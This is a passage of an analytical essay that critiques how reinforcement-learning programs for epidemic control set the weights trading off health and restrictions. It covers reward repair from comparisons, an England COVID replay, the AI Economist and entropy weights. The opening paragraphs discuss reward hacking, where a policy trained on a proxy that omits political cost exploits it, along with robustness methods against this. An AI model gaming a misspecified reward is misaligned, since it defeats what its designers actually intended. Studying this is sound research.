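The penalty on unusual situations prevented the collapse that the proxy caused on its own, but it achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward would have. The result was also sensitive to the penalty's strength, λ. With λ at 0.012 the true reward was −10.60, but with λ at 0.006 it was −58.08, worse than with no penalty. With a second way of measuring the distance, the true reward varied less, from −12.59 to −10.68 over a hundredfold range of strengths. Picking the best strength for either measure required the true reward, which a designer who has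 forgotten political cost doesn't have.

The method also contains a value judgement. Its base policy imitates what governments did, so the penalty favours their habits, including any habit of waiting until hospitals fill up. It would make the program less likely to restrict early, whether doing so was a mistake or an improvement. This caution makes much more sense to someone who thinks past governments struck roughly the right balance than to someone who thinks they acted too late.

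In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The designer no longer has to define political cost, but still has to choose the correlation and the reference policy. Choosing a low correlation makes the trained policy more cautious.

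### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward itself. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The program trains on the current reward, which at the start is the designer's proxy.
2. The researchers run the trained policy and a reference policy in the simulator, 79 times each for the epidemic task.
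3. A rater compares every run of one with every run of the other, which makes 6,241 pairs, and picks the better run in each pair.
4. A neural network learns a correction from these choices, and the researchers add it to the proxy reward.

The correction stays close to zero where the rater agrees with the proxy. Where the rater disagrees, the method tends to lower the reward of the rejected run rather than raise that of the preferred one, which is useful when designers have accidentally rewarded something bad. This tendency fades as comparisons accumulate, so the method can also repair other errors.

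In the epidemic task, the proxy again leaves out political cost and the reference policy again imitates past strategies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that training on the proxy produces a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. Pan and colleagues described a different result, in which early action kept the average level of restrictions low. A long lockdown with few infections is easier to condemn than early action because it burdens people every day, and an adequate economic term in the proxy should have discouraged it even without a political term.

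Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report performance on a scale where the reference policy's true reward is 0 and that of a policy trained on the true reward is 1. Converted to this scale, Laidlaw and colleagues' best result is about 0.2 and their result for the proxy alone is about −1.8. After two rounds, or 12,482 comparisons, the repaired reward produced much better epidemic policies than any rival method. New policies trained on the final repaired reward scored close to 1. The method also worked when the fault was a penalty on critical cases that was 20 times too low. This kind of error had done no harm in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

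No person made any of these comparisons. A formula chose between the runs, using the true reward with political cost included:

probability of preferring run A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

A run that scores two points higher than its rival therefore wins about 88% of the time. This is standard practice in the field and fairly tests whether the method can recover a reward from choices, but it doesn't test whether people would make those choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting this many judgements from experts would be prohibitively expensive. Each pair consists of two epidemics that each last 192 steps. At one minute per pair, a single round would take one person about 104 hours.

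Real raters would also be less consistent. The researchers tested noisier choices only in a toy task where a robot waters tomatoes. Slightly more noise made no difference, but doubling the noise setting lowered performance.

Disagreement between raters is a bigger problem than noise, because the formula assumes that all the choices reflect a single reward. If 60% of raters prefer a run with late restrictions and 40% prefer one with early restrictions, the formula makes the late run's reward about 0.4 points higher, whether the raters are sharply divided or all nearly indifferent.

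The choice of raters could therefore determine whether the system keeps restricting early. A panel of epidemiologists might prefer the early-restricting runs that Pan and colleagues classed as misaligned, in which case the method would leave the proxy almost unchanged. It would train the behaviour away if the raters were, for example, restaurant owners who rejected those runs. Ministers might choose differently before and after an election. The algorithm does not specify who should sit on the panel.

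*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) makes the comparisons much easier to answer. The rater chooses between two imagined outcomes that differ in at most two respects, for example few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. A member of the public could answer such questions, much as Dutch citizens have done in surveys. But in these experiments, one language model plays the stakeholder and another the facilitator to settle which quantities should count. The choices between outcomes then come either from a formula or from a language model that has read a written statement of the aims.

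When a language model makes the choices, the result for early prevention depends on the wording of the statement. If the statement said to avoid strict rules while infections are low, a model that followed it would mark down early restrictions every time. The person who wrote the statement would already have made the choice that the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

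## Weights set with expert advice in a replay of England's epidemic

Developers who are unsure how to set the weights can consult epidemic experts. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) did this in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, where a program chose the restrictions in a replay of 300 days of England's epidemic from August 2020. They based the penalty for restrictions on simulation experiments and discussions with epidemiological experts. They report that the program's restrictions led to much less strain on intensive care than the government's measures did.

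### How the replay works

Every ten days the program chooses among four levels of restriction: none, mild closures (such as the "rule of six" for gatherings), a semi-lockdown in which people work from home, and full lockdown. Each level has its own transmission rate in an SEIR model with extra groups for vaccinated people and intensive-care patients.

The program receives only one kind of epidemic data, the daily number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. It keeps 500 versions of the model, each with different transmission rates and a different estimate of the number of people infected. When a new count arrives, the program favours the versions that predicted it well and replaces poor ones with altered copies of good ones. Data from March to August 2020 provided the starting set. For each decision, the program draws 25 versions and simulates 100 days ahead with each.

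Different restrictions would have produced different patient numbers, so the replay could not use the real counts. Iannucci and colleagues instead fitted their model to the whole period up to June 2021 and used it to simulate the counts that would have followed each choice. When given the government's actual measures, the model closely tracks the real intensive-care figures.

They tested two controllers, which turn patient numbers into restrictions in different ways. The first is a threshold rule with three numbers. An invented example is mild closures from 200 patients, semi-lockdown from 800 and full lockdown from 2,000. The program tries a few thousand combinations and keeps the one with the best average score. The second is a Q-learner. Like EpidemiOptim's network, it predicts the future reward of each restriction level, but it stores the predictions in a table with a row for each of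 200 ranges of patient numbers. Before every decision, it trains on 80,000 simulated runs for each model version. A simpler Q-learner that learned only from the replay's 30 decisions reacted too late, which led to a higher peak than in the real epidemic.

### The price of a day of lockdown

As long as the number of patients stays at or below a "crash" threshold, each day's score is

reward = − patients in intensive care − w × C

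where w is the weight on restrictions, set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The cost C depends on the level and on l, the number of consecutive days at that level or a stricter one:

- No restrictions: C = 0
- Mild closures: C = 50 × log(1 + l)
- Semi-lockdown: C = 200 × l
- Full lockdown: C = 800 × l

One patient in intensive care for one day costs one point, so the formula converts any day of restrictions into occupied beds.

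| Day of restrictions | Equivalent in occupied beds, w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th day of mild closures | 34 | 86 | 137 |
| 30th day of semi-lockdown | 1,200 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| 1st day of full lockdown | 160 | 400 | 640 |
| 8th day of full lockdown | 1,280 | 3,200 | 5,120 |
| 30th day of full lockdown | 4,800 | 12,000 | 19,200 |

England had about 3,700 COVID-19 patients in intensive care at that winter's peak. At a weight of 0.8, the sixth day of a lockdown already carries a larger penalty than all of those patients combined.

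The benefit of a lockdown comes weeks later and is spread over many days, so the total bed-days it avoids matter more than the occupancy on any one day. Patients in the model stay for ten days on average. At a weight of 0.2, the first day of full lockdown is therefore worth imposing if it keeps about 16 people out of intensive care, and the 30th day is worth imposing if it keeps out about 480. At a weight of 0.8, these thresholds rise to about 64 and 1,920 people.

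The penalty rises with each consecutive day, but the count for full lockdown restarts from one after any break, however short. At a weight of 0.2, thirty days of lockdown in a row add 74,400 points, while three ten-day lockdowns separated by ten days without restrictions add 26,400. The third lockdown therefore gets the same penalty as the first, though a shopkeeper who has had to close three times in 50 days might find it more harmful.

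Both controllers also choose a level from the number of patients alone, regardless of how long a lockdown has lasted. At 1,000 patients, the same rule gives the same level on day 5 of a lockdown as on day 50. The program recalculates its rule every ten days, which may partly compensate. Iannucci and colleagues note that l could be included in the state, but leave it out for simplicity.

Above the crash threshold, a flat penalty replaces both terms of the formula. The paper sets the threshold at 6,000 patients and the penalty at 100,000 points per day when it defines the reward, but gives 5,000 patients and 1,000,000 points for the experiments. The second penalty also has a stray minus sign that would turn it into a bonus.

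The two pairs reflect quite different attitudes to an overwhelmed health service. With the first, a day above the threshold is about 17 times as bad as a day with exactly 6,000 patients. At a weight of 0.8, each day of a full lockdown from the 157th onwards counts as worse than a day above the threshold, so a controller could raise its score by letting the hospitals overflow. With the second pair, a day above the threshold is 200 times as bad as a day with 5,000 patients, and no day of lockdown within the 300 days can count as that bad, so the pair comes close to an absolute ban on exceeding the threshold.

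With either pair, additional patients beyond the threshold don't change the score, so a day with 20,000 patients scores the same as a day with 6,001. Kompella and colleagues did the reverse in their simulated town, counting only the patients beyond capacity. Restrictions don't change the score above the threshold either, so the scoring encourages a full lockdown if that will bring the number back down. If nothing can bring it down within the 100 simulated days, every option scores the same and the scoring provides no incentive to limit the damage.

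The reward also has no term for deaths, and the model moves everyone who leaves intensive care into the recovered group. Many people in England who died of COVID-19 were old or frail and never entered intensive care, so the reward counts them neither as patients nor as deaths.

### A readable rule or a higher score

At a weight of 0.2, both controllers imposed strict measures, and both had fewer patients and a better score than the government. At 0.5 and 0.8 they tended to avoid strict measures, even where this meant more patients in intensive care. The two scored similarly at 0.2, but the Q-learner did better at the higher weights and its results varied less over ten repetitions.

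Iannucci and colleagues present this as a choice between transparency and performance. A hospital manager or a member of parliament can check the threshold rule by comparing one published statistic with three numbers. Bolshov and Chumachenko call the lack of interpretability in this field a "critical methodological gap", so a side-by-side test of both kinds of controller is useful.

The difference in score is a poor measure of how much readability lowers performance, though, because the two controllers discount the future differently. Both use a discount factor of 0.95, but the threshold rule applies it per day and the Q-learner per ten-day block. The million-point penalty for a day above the crash threshold 90 days from now counts for about 9,900 points in the search for thresholds and about 630,000 in the Q-learner's training. The threshold search therefore gives little weight to anything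 beyond the next few weeks, although infections take weeks to show up in intensive care. After the first decision, it also looks only near the previous thresholds, to save computing time. Iannucci and colleagues attribute the Q-learner's lead to its flexibility and efficiency, but a threshold rule with the same discounting might have closed some of the gap.

The threshold rule is also less predictable than it looks, since the program may move the thresholds every ten days. A restaurant owner could read today's rule and still not know at what number of patients the restaurant would have to close next month. The Q-learner is less opaque than a neural network, because its policy is a table with 200 rows, which a ministry could print. The table would be difficult to explain, though, because nothing in the method prevents it from recommending a lockdown at 900 patients and milder measures at 950.

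If a gap in score remained after a fair comparison, somebody would still have to decide how many bed-days a readable rule is worth. The reward function can't be used to decide this, because it has no term for being able to explain a decision.

### Judging the government by a later formula

The claim to have outperformed the government depends on a score that ministers never agreed to. Ministers were also considering schools, Christmas gatherings and the public finances, and they received scientific and economic advice through separate channels. The formula has no term for schooling. England's November 2020 lockdown kept schools open, while the January 2021 lockdown closed them to most pupils, a difference that matters a great deal to parents.

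Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their results benefit from the reward function they chose, and say they tried to control for this by testing several weights. But changing w only scales the whole penalty for restrictions up or down. It leaves the ratio between semi-lockdown and full lockdown at one to four, keeps the count that restarts after every break, and adds no term for deaths or schools.

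They make a stronger argument in their conclusion, where they compare policies at roughly equal social cost. They put the government's actual measures into the cost formula and report that, with costs calibrated to match, both controllers still reduced the intensive-care burden substantially. If this result holds, the controllers' advantage does not depend on the weight.

However, cost is still measured by the formula for C, which penalises long lockdowns especially heavily. England's stay-at-home rule in early 2021 lasted about 80 days. Counted as one unbroken full lockdown, it would give a C of about 2.6 million before weighting. A policy that alternated ten days of full lockdown with ten days of freedom for the entire 300 days would give 660,000, about a quarter as much, with nearly twice as many days of lockdown. The controllers may not have done anything so extreme, but a policy of "comparable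 socio-economic cost" could still include many extra days of restrictions. A count of the days spent at each level would be easier for a sceptic to accept.

The controllers may also have been given better information than ministers had. Their algorithms take the recorded vaccination numbers for all 300 days as input. If the 100-day simulations use those numbers, as the model's equations suggest, then plans made in October 2020 already accounted for the start of vaccination in December and its pace. The simulated epidemic was also simpler than the real one, because its four transmission rates stay the same, whereas the government faced the more contagious Alpha variant that winter.

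In the printed settings, an unvaccinated infectious person also has a slightly higher daily chance of entering intensive care than of recovering, which would send about half of these people to intensive care. The real share was far below one in ten. Unless this is a misprint, the simulation matches the real patient counts with far too few infections, so hardly anyone in it becomes immune by catching the virus.

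Iannucci and colleagues conclude from the replay that it is better to intervene slightly earlier and to relax strict measures somewhat earlier too. They say they don't mean this as criticism of decisions made at the time. The advice is plausible, and the case for intervening earlier agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for the first wave. The advice is also much easier to defend than the claim that the program did better than the government, because it doesn't depend on the exact weight given to the 30th day of lockdown.

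### What epidemiologists can settle

When the paper sets out the formula for its cost function, it calls the numbers "illustrative" and says the reward is not a core contribution. In the conclusion, it says that simulations and consultation with experts ensure that the cost function reflects realistic trade-offs. It doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, what they were asked or which numbers they changed.

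Epidemiologists can estimate much of what such a system needs, including how much a semi-lockdown slows transmission, how long patients stay in intensive care and how soon an overrun hospital starts turning people away. They may also know something about compliance. To estimate the social harm of a lockdown, a government would also need economists to assess lost income and education researchers to assess lost learning. But training in epidemiology gives no special authority to decide how many stays in intensive care justify another day of lockdown.

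People with similar training also disagree on how to weigh the harm of restrictions. Beregi and Parag, who work in an epidemiology department at Imperial College London, gave every day of lockdown the same penalty, while the formula of Iannucci and colleagues penalises the 30th day 30 times as much as the first. Part of this disagreement is factual, and surveys of savings, loneliness and compliance could narrow it.

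Simulation experiments can bring in the experts' values without anyone noticing. Suppose that a team tries several weights for full lockdown, shows the resulting policies to epidemiologists and keeps the weight that produces the most sensible-looking policy. The chosen weight, 800, would then reflect when those epidemiologists think a country should lock down. This is a legitimate way to find out their preferences, but a program trained with that weight would be carrying them out, and it would score better than the government partly because the government had different preferences. Iannucci and colleagues don't describe their procedure in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

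Their main reply to such worries is that policymakers can freely change the reward. This is more convincing here than for systems that take days to retrain, because the program makes a new plan every ten days, so a new weight could take effect at the next decision. They also say future work should involve policymakers and economists in setting the costs.

A minister who wanted to change the weight would need to know whether a small change could transform the recommendation. In *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2025) studied a disease that keeps circulating because immunity fades. They multiply the cost of infections by a severity weight, which they describe as partly subjective because it encodes "normative or cultural judgments". In their main example, the best long-run policy is to do nothing if the weight is below about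 4.4. Just above that, the best policy is to cut transmission roughly in half, which lowers the share of people infected at any time from about 4.5% to 0.2%. In the journal version, published in August 2026, they softened the general finding, saying that the best response is "typically" all or nothing and that intermediate levels are optimal only in restricted conditions.

Gemignani, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time responses to epidemics*, found a similar jump in policies learned by a neural network on a model of COVID-19 in Italy. With 30% of the weight on the economic and social costs of restrictions, the learned policy kept hospital demand well below capacity. With 40%, demand reached capacity and briefly exceeded it. They call this a "razor blade" effect, and they tested extra weights near the switching point to locate it. Iannucci and colleagues tested only three weights,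 so their results would not show a sudden switch between 0.2 and 0.5.

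## Weights taken from data: past US state policies and a statistical formula

Some researchers take the weight from data rather than choosing it by hand. One approach infers from governments' past decisions the priorities that would explain them. Economists have done this since at least the 1970s, for example with decisions to close railways. Another approach applies a statistical formula to data from the epidemic. Both could spare developers a choice they have no authority to make, and the first could replace it with the judgement of elected officials.

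### Fifty-one jurisdictions and one formula

The AI Economist, a research system from the software company Salesforce, uses reinforcement learning to design economic policy. Its developers first used it on income tax. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) then applied it to COVID-19, in a simulation fitted to American data. This version learns how strict restrictions should be in each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and how much the federal government should pay in subsidies.

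Trott and colleagues score each jurisdiction with a measure of social welfare:

F = aH + (1 − a)E

H is a health index that falls as COVID-19 deaths rise, and E is an economic index based on output and subsidies. The weight on health, a, lies between 0 and 1. Two imaginary policies fix the ends of both scales. Full opening throughout the epidemic gives an H of 0 and an E of 1, and full closure gives an H of 1 and an E of 0.

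This normalisation makes the indices easy to read but hides the exchange rate between deaths and money, much as the divisors in EpidemiOptim do. Suppose that in one state full opening would cause 20,000 more deaths than full closure, full closure would cost $100 billion, and both indices vary linearly between these extremes. A weight of 0.5 then equates one death with $5 million. In a state with the same closure cost but only 5,000 extra deaths from full opening, the same weight equates one death with $20 million. Two governors with the same weight could therefore put very different dollar values on a life, so ranking governors by their weights would be a poor measure of how much each cared about deaths.

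### From restrictions to a weight

Trott and colleagues inferred each state's weight from the restrictions it imposed, by looking for the value of a at which those restrictions would have maximised F. They did the same for the federal government.

In an invented example of such an inference, a state's restrictions gave an H of 0.8 and an E of 0.7, so it got most of the health benefit of full closure for less than a third of the economic loss. If the governor was maximising F, these restrictions must score at least as well as full opening, which requires a weight on H of at least 0.27, and at least as well as full closure, which requires a weight of at most 0.78. Almost any moderate set of priorities falls within that range.

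To narrow the range, an analyst has to compare the real restrictions with others close to them. Suppose that slightly stricter rules would have raised H by 0.02 and lowered E by 0.03, and that slightly looser rules would have done the reverse. The governor stayed between the two, so the gain and the loss must have balanced:

0.02 × a = 0.03 × (1 − a)

This gives a weight of 0.6. But nobody observed the effects of the slightly stricter rules, so the figures of 0.02 and 0.03 have to come from the simulator. If the stricter rules would really have lowered E by only 0.01, the governor's same choice implies a weight of 0.33. The inferred weight therefore depends as much on the modeller's estimate of what would have happened under stricter rules as on what the governor did.

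### Results and disclaimers

With the inferred weights, federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned policies than in a simulation of the real policies, and 33 of the 51 jurisdictions were better off. The learned policies paid out $35 billion in subsidies, about $105 per resident, compared with $630 billion, about $1,900 per resident, in reality.

The 4.7% is hard to interpret because a percentage gain depends on where the scale has its zero. A rise in F from 0.700 to 0.733 is a gain of 4.7%, but if the designers had added 1 to every score, which would change no ranking, the same improvement would be a gain of 1.9%. The number of jurisdictions that gained doesn't depend on the zero. Eighteen did no better by the priorities that Trott and colleagues had attributed to them. Some may have done worse because of the cut in subsidies, which count towards a state's economic index.

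The policies are log-linear, which makes them simple enough for people to inspect, and the best ones react strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates. They performed well even when Trott and colleagues deliberately made the simulator's infection rates too high or too low. This is a useful test of how the policies handle errors about the virus, but it doesn't test for errors in the weights.

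Trott and colleagues also quadrupled the federal government's weight on health, and the recommended subsidies rose about 126-fold, from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Subsidies presumably help health in the simulation by making closures more affordable for the states. A federal official with only a rough idea of the right weight would learn very little from such a wide range.

Smaller changes in the weights can also matter. *Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* (2020) describes a model with separate weights on lives, the economy and social costs. With all three at 1, the best plan starts without a lockdown. Raising the weight on lives to 1.35 makes the lockdown longer, and raising it further produces a constant lockdown until near the end. Weights inferred from past decisions would have to be accurate to within a third to distinguish between these plans, which seems hard to achieve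 with data from 2020.

Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* (2021), a post about the ethics of the project, calls the work a proof of concept that is "not designed to inform, evaluate, or develop real-world policy". It is surprising that this rules out evaluation, since the project's main result compares the learned policies with what governments did.

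They also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility before releasing the research. The consultancy warned that a simulation has a "veneer of precision and objectivity", and that officials might adjust the parameters until the program produced the recommendation they already wanted. In response, Salesforce left controls for changing the trade-off out of its public website. People who wanted the code had to give their name and intended use and accept a code of conduct.

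These precautions make misuse harder, but they also left visitors to Salesforce's website without a slider like EpidemiOptim's. Visitors could read that the learned policies improved welfare but couldn't find out whether they would still do so with another weight. An inferred weight needs this kind of check more than an invented one does, because people are more likely to mistake it for a measurement.

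### What governors knew, could do and wanted

A governor's restrictions reveal a weight only if the governor knew roughly what each option would lead to, was free to choose between them, and chose according to how much the outcomes mattered.

The assumption that governors knew what their policies would do is doubtful for the first months of the pandemic, when tests were scarce and estimates of how many infected people would die varied widely. An analyst who infers the weight with a simulator fitted afterwards assumes the governor knew things that nobody knew at the time. Suppose a governor thinks that another week of closure would cost $1 billion and save 100 lives, and decides that $10 million per life is too much. If the week would really have saved 1,000 lives, the analyst concludes that the governor wouldn't pay even $1 million to save a life.

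International comparisons can produce strange results. In 2020, the University of Exeter publicised a study that derived a "price of life" from the dates on which countries locked down. The price was around $100,000 in the United Kingdom, the United States and Italy, $1.03 million in Germany, $6.7 million in South Korea and $11.6 million in New Zealand. The calculation assumes that if a government could have locked down earlier but didn't, it judged that the extra lives saved would not be worth the cost.

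German ministers probably didn't value a life ten times as highly as British ministers did. They may have had better test data or acted on different scientific advice. South Korea had lived through an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015 and had prepared for another outbreak. The study can't distinguish a government that knew what was coming and accepted it from one that noticed too late.

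Governments also differed in how freely they could choose their policies. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin struck down the state's stay-at-home order, so the reopening that followed is weak evidence of what the governor wanted. American states couldn't close their borders to one another as Australia closed its borders to the world. Many people stayed at home before any government told them to, which reduced both infections and output but isn't evidence of official priorities.

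Fujii, Kawawaki and colleagues (2022) tried to deal with this by splitting the differences between countries into constraint, meaning the combinations of deaths and lost output open to a country, and preference, meaning the combination it picked. They found large differences in both, and concluded that Japan and Australia, among others, were willing to give up a lot of output to reduce deaths. This is a clear improvement on treating every outcome as a choice, but the split depends on how well the model describes the constraints. If the model leaves out a court ruling or a shortage of tests, the effect of that constraint is counted as preference.

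Even a well-informed and free governor may have had other aims. VoxEU's *Valuating health vs wealth* notes that politicians need voters to re-elect them, so the public's view of health and wealth during the pandemic affected these decisions. This could be seen as a merit because the weight then partly reflects what residents wanted, though swing voters have more influence on an election than other residents do. A governor may also copy a neighbouring state or follow a party line.

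The formula also assumes that only deaths and the economy mattered. Because it has just two terms, H and E, every motive has to be assigned to one or the other. A governor who reopened schools for the pupils' sake, or kept churches open out of respect for religious freedom, therefore appears to have cared more about output.

### Beating governors by their own standard

Inferring weights from the governors' decisions assumes that they chose optimally, which is a problem when the weights are then used to improve on those decisions. If the governors did choose optimally, a program can score higher by their weights only by using information or options that they lacked. If they did not, the program can beat them without that advantage, but the assumption used to infer the weights is false, so the more the program improves on their decisions, the less reason there is to trust the weights.

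For example, Trott and colleagues chose the federal weight to fit a government that spent $630 billion on subsidies, but the program then recommended $35 billion under the same weight. It seems much more likely that the formula misdescribes Congress's standards than that Congress spent 18 times too much by those standards. Many members of Congress wanted to keep laid-off workers from losing their homes, but E adds up a whole state's economy without regard to who gets the money. Business for Social Responsibility similarly warned that job losses could be especially severe for people who receive no financial support.

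The best reply is that choices reveal people's weights with some error, because people often fall short of their own aims. Suppose a governor with a true weight of 0.6 acts as if it were 0.5 in half the weeks and 0.7 in the other half. The average over a year is about 0.6, and a program that applied 0.6 every week would do better than the governor by the governor's own standard. Statisticians can model this by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did for their simulated raters. On this view, a gain of 4.7% is about what one would expect from replacing fallible officials with a consistent rule.

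This answers the logical objection, and I see no reason why weights could never be inferred from imperfect choices. But the inference works only if the errors cancel out, and many errors in 2020 were in the same direction.

In the same invented state, stricter rules would raise H by 0.02 and lower E by 0.03. A governor with a weight of 0.6 who forecasts this correctly sees no reason to tighten or loosen the rules. Neither does a governor with a weight of 0.75 who expects only half the health benefit, 0.01, because 0.01 × 0.75 equals 0.03 × 0.25. The two impose identical restrictions, so it is impossible to tell from their record which one underestimated the health benefit. A program trained with a weight of 0.6 would treat the second governor's forecasting error as a preference and keep repeating it even after the forecasts had improved.

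Researchers could reduce this problem by using the forecasts that governors had at the time, where these survive, instead of a simulator fitted later. They could also ask people directly about their priorities, though the answers have their own weaknesses.

### From past choices to future ones

Even if someone overcame these difficulties and recovered the exact weight behind a state's decisions, it would only describe what officials chose in 2020. Using it to recommend restrictions in a later epidemic requires a value judgement, for instance that the state should keep weighing deaths against lost income as it did before.

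That judgement has some merit, because elected officials made the decisions in public and voters could remove them. A health department arguably has more reason to use a weight based on their record than one a developer picked to make a simulation run. Using their record also encourages consistency, since a state that accepted heavy losses to prevent deaths in one year should have a reason for refusing to do so in another.

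Voters removed some of the officials who set these policies, in some cases because of their restrictions. A system that kept the weight inferred from their decisions would continue a policy that voters had rejected. It would also preserve any neglect in those decisions. If a state did little for nursing homes because their residents had few advocates, the inferred weight on health would be lower, and the system would be less likely to protect nursing homes next time.

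Asking the decision maker about an inferred weight is easier to defend than building it straight into the program. An analyst could tell a governor that last winter's restrictions imply a price of about $2 million per death avoided, and ask whether that was the intention. A governor who is shocked by the figure might change the weight. If the governor replies that the closures were mainly about schools, the formula is missing a term.

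### Weights from a statistical formula

*H2-MARL* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) took its weights from figures for the epidemic itself. The system, one of the thirteen in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review, restricts travel within four Chinese cities: Guangzhou, Wuxi, Ezhou and the centre of Chongqing. Each city consists of township-sized divisions, from 27 in Ezhou to 167 in Guangzhou. Every day, a separate learning program for each division sets the share of usual trips allowed from there to every other division. The researchers estimated the usual trips from more than a billion mobile-phone records.

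The reward for each division is the usual weighted sum, where w₁ weights hospital strain and w₂ weights lost mobility.

Luo and colleagues object that earlier researchers who used weighted sums overlooked the relative importance of the objectives, and that weights should adapt as conditions change. They therefore calculate w₁ and w₂ by the entropy weight method, which they say provides "an objective value for the weights". The calculation starts with a series of T daily values for each harm and has three steps:

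1. Divide each day's value by the sum over all days, to get that day's share, p.
2. Calculate the entropy of the series, e = − (1 / ln T) × the sum of p × ln p. This is 1 if every day has the same value, and 0 if the whole total falls on one day.
3. Set w₁ = (1 − e₁) / (2 − e₁ − e₂), where e₁ is the entropy of hospital strain and e₂ that of lost mobility. The other weight, w₂, is 1 − w₁.

The more unevenly a harm is spread over the days, the more weight it gets. An invented four-day example shows what this means.

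| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital strain | 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Lost mobility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.774 | 99.2% |

Hospital strain gets almost no weight because it hardly changes. If it were ten times as high every day, the shares would be the same, and so would the weights. The weights would also be the same if the first row counted deaths and the second counted cancelled shopping trips, because the calculation doesn't include how bad either harm is.

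The order of the days makes no difference either. Hospital numbers that double every day have the same entropy as the same numbers in reverse, so hospital strain gets the same weight whether the epidemic is growing or fading. If hospitals are full every day for a month, their numbers have an entropy of 1, and hospital strain gets a weight of zero as long as lost mobility varies at all. If the system recalculates the weights during an epidemic, a policy that keeps hospital numbers steady reduces the weight on hospital strain.

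Bolshov and Chumachenko see the method more favourably, writing that the weights track "whichever objective is currently more critical" and so help to explain the system's decisions. The weights can track this early in an outbreak, when hospital numbers are rising fast and becoming urgent. But when hospital numbers level off at a high level, they are still urgent, and the formula gives more weight to the less critical objective.

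The result also depends on how the designer normalises the series before the first step. Luo and colleagues use normalised series and treat both harms as "negative indicators", meaning lower is better, but they don't state the normalisation formula. The choice of formula greatly affects the result for the four days above.

| Normalisation before step 1 | Weight on hospital strain | Weight on lost mobility |
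|---|---|---|
| None, or division by a constant | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Lowest day set to 0, highest day to 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Highest day set to 0, lowest day to 1 | 55% | 45% |

The third version is a common way to treat indicators where lower is better, and it makes hospital strain the main concern instead of a negligible one. The method is supposed to remove the designer's judgement, but which concern comes first still depends on a technical choice that few readers would notice.

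Entropy weights make more sense for comparing a fixed list of options. If a city is choosing between five waterworks sites that all cost the same, giving cost no weight does no harm, because cost can't help it decide. Even for this use, Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) argue in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making* that the method's rationality is questionable, partly because series with many zeros distort the weights. They base this on simulated choices between water sources. Luo and colleagues cite this article as their source for the method but don't discuss its criticism. A division without travel restrictions has a mobility loss of zero, so zeros could easily arise in their data too.

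### What the weights contributed to the results

In Guangzhou and Ezhou, the full system had fewer hospital patients and allowed more travel than all four rival strategies (three hand-written rules and an earlier learning system). In Guangzhou, it allowed 63% of trips with a daily average of 18 patients, while the earlier learning system allowed 54% with an average of 25. Because the full system did better on both harms, its advantage doesn't depend on how they are weighted.

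To find out what the entropy weights added, Luo and colleagues also trained a version without them, which in effect counts both harms equally.

| City | Trips allowed, with entropy weights | Trips allowed, without | Average patients, with entropy weights | Average patients, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 63% | 31% | 18 | 14 |
| Wuxi | 56% | 54% | 93 | 168 |
| Chongqing (centre) | 57% | 43% | 16 | 48 |
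| Ezhou | 58% | 31% | 28 | 67 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights help the system balance its two objectives. But in three of the cities, the version with entropy weights did better on both harms, which a change of weights alone can't explain. A policy that is worse on both harms scores lower under any positive weights, including equal ones, so the version without entropy weights must have failed to find the best policy for its own reward. The entropy weights may have made training easier, which would be useful, but that doesn't show that they set the right priority. Only Guangzhou had a real trade-off, with twice as much travel but about 29% more patients, and whether that is better depends on what the city's residents care about.

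The overall score that Luo and colleagues use to compare strategies doesn't settle this. It rescales each harm between the best and worst results in the comparison, then measures the distance from an ideal point, counting both harms equally and without using the entropy weights. The score also depends on which other strategies are in the comparison, so the same results for Wuxi score 0.21 in one comparison and 0.00, the best possible score, in another.

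Luo and colleagues say that their system "achieves Pareto optimality" because it had the lowest score in all four cities, but scoring lower than a few alternatives doesn't show that no better policy exists. A low score also doesn't rule out other reasonable choices. In Wuxi, one of the hand-written rules led to 85% fewer patients than the learned policy, but it allowed only 21% of trips and didn't end the outbreak within the time limit.

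The developers also made several value judgements outside the weights. They count a strategy as successful only when every division has fewer than one new infection, which amounts to a policy of elimination. They end a training run with a large penalty if more than a fifth of the divisions exceed a limit on hospital patients or on accumulated restrictions. And they define hospital strain by a formula with a constant, h, that they set by hand:

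hospital strain = 0.8 × e^(patients / h)

With h at 72, a division with 72 patients has a strain of about 2.2. Halving h raises the strain to 5.9, and doubling h lowers it to 1.3. Luo and colleagues tested all three values in Guangzhou. The learned policy allowed 42% of trips with h at 36, 63% with h at 72 and 84% with h at 144, while the average number of patients rose from 14 to 18 and then to 28. With h at 144, the city no longer met the target for new infections. All three tests used the entropy weights, but raising h, a constant chosen by the developers, from 36 to 144 still doubled the amount of travel. Luo and colleagues give no reason for setting h at 72.

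## A range of policies without fixed weights: Belgium's exit from lockdown

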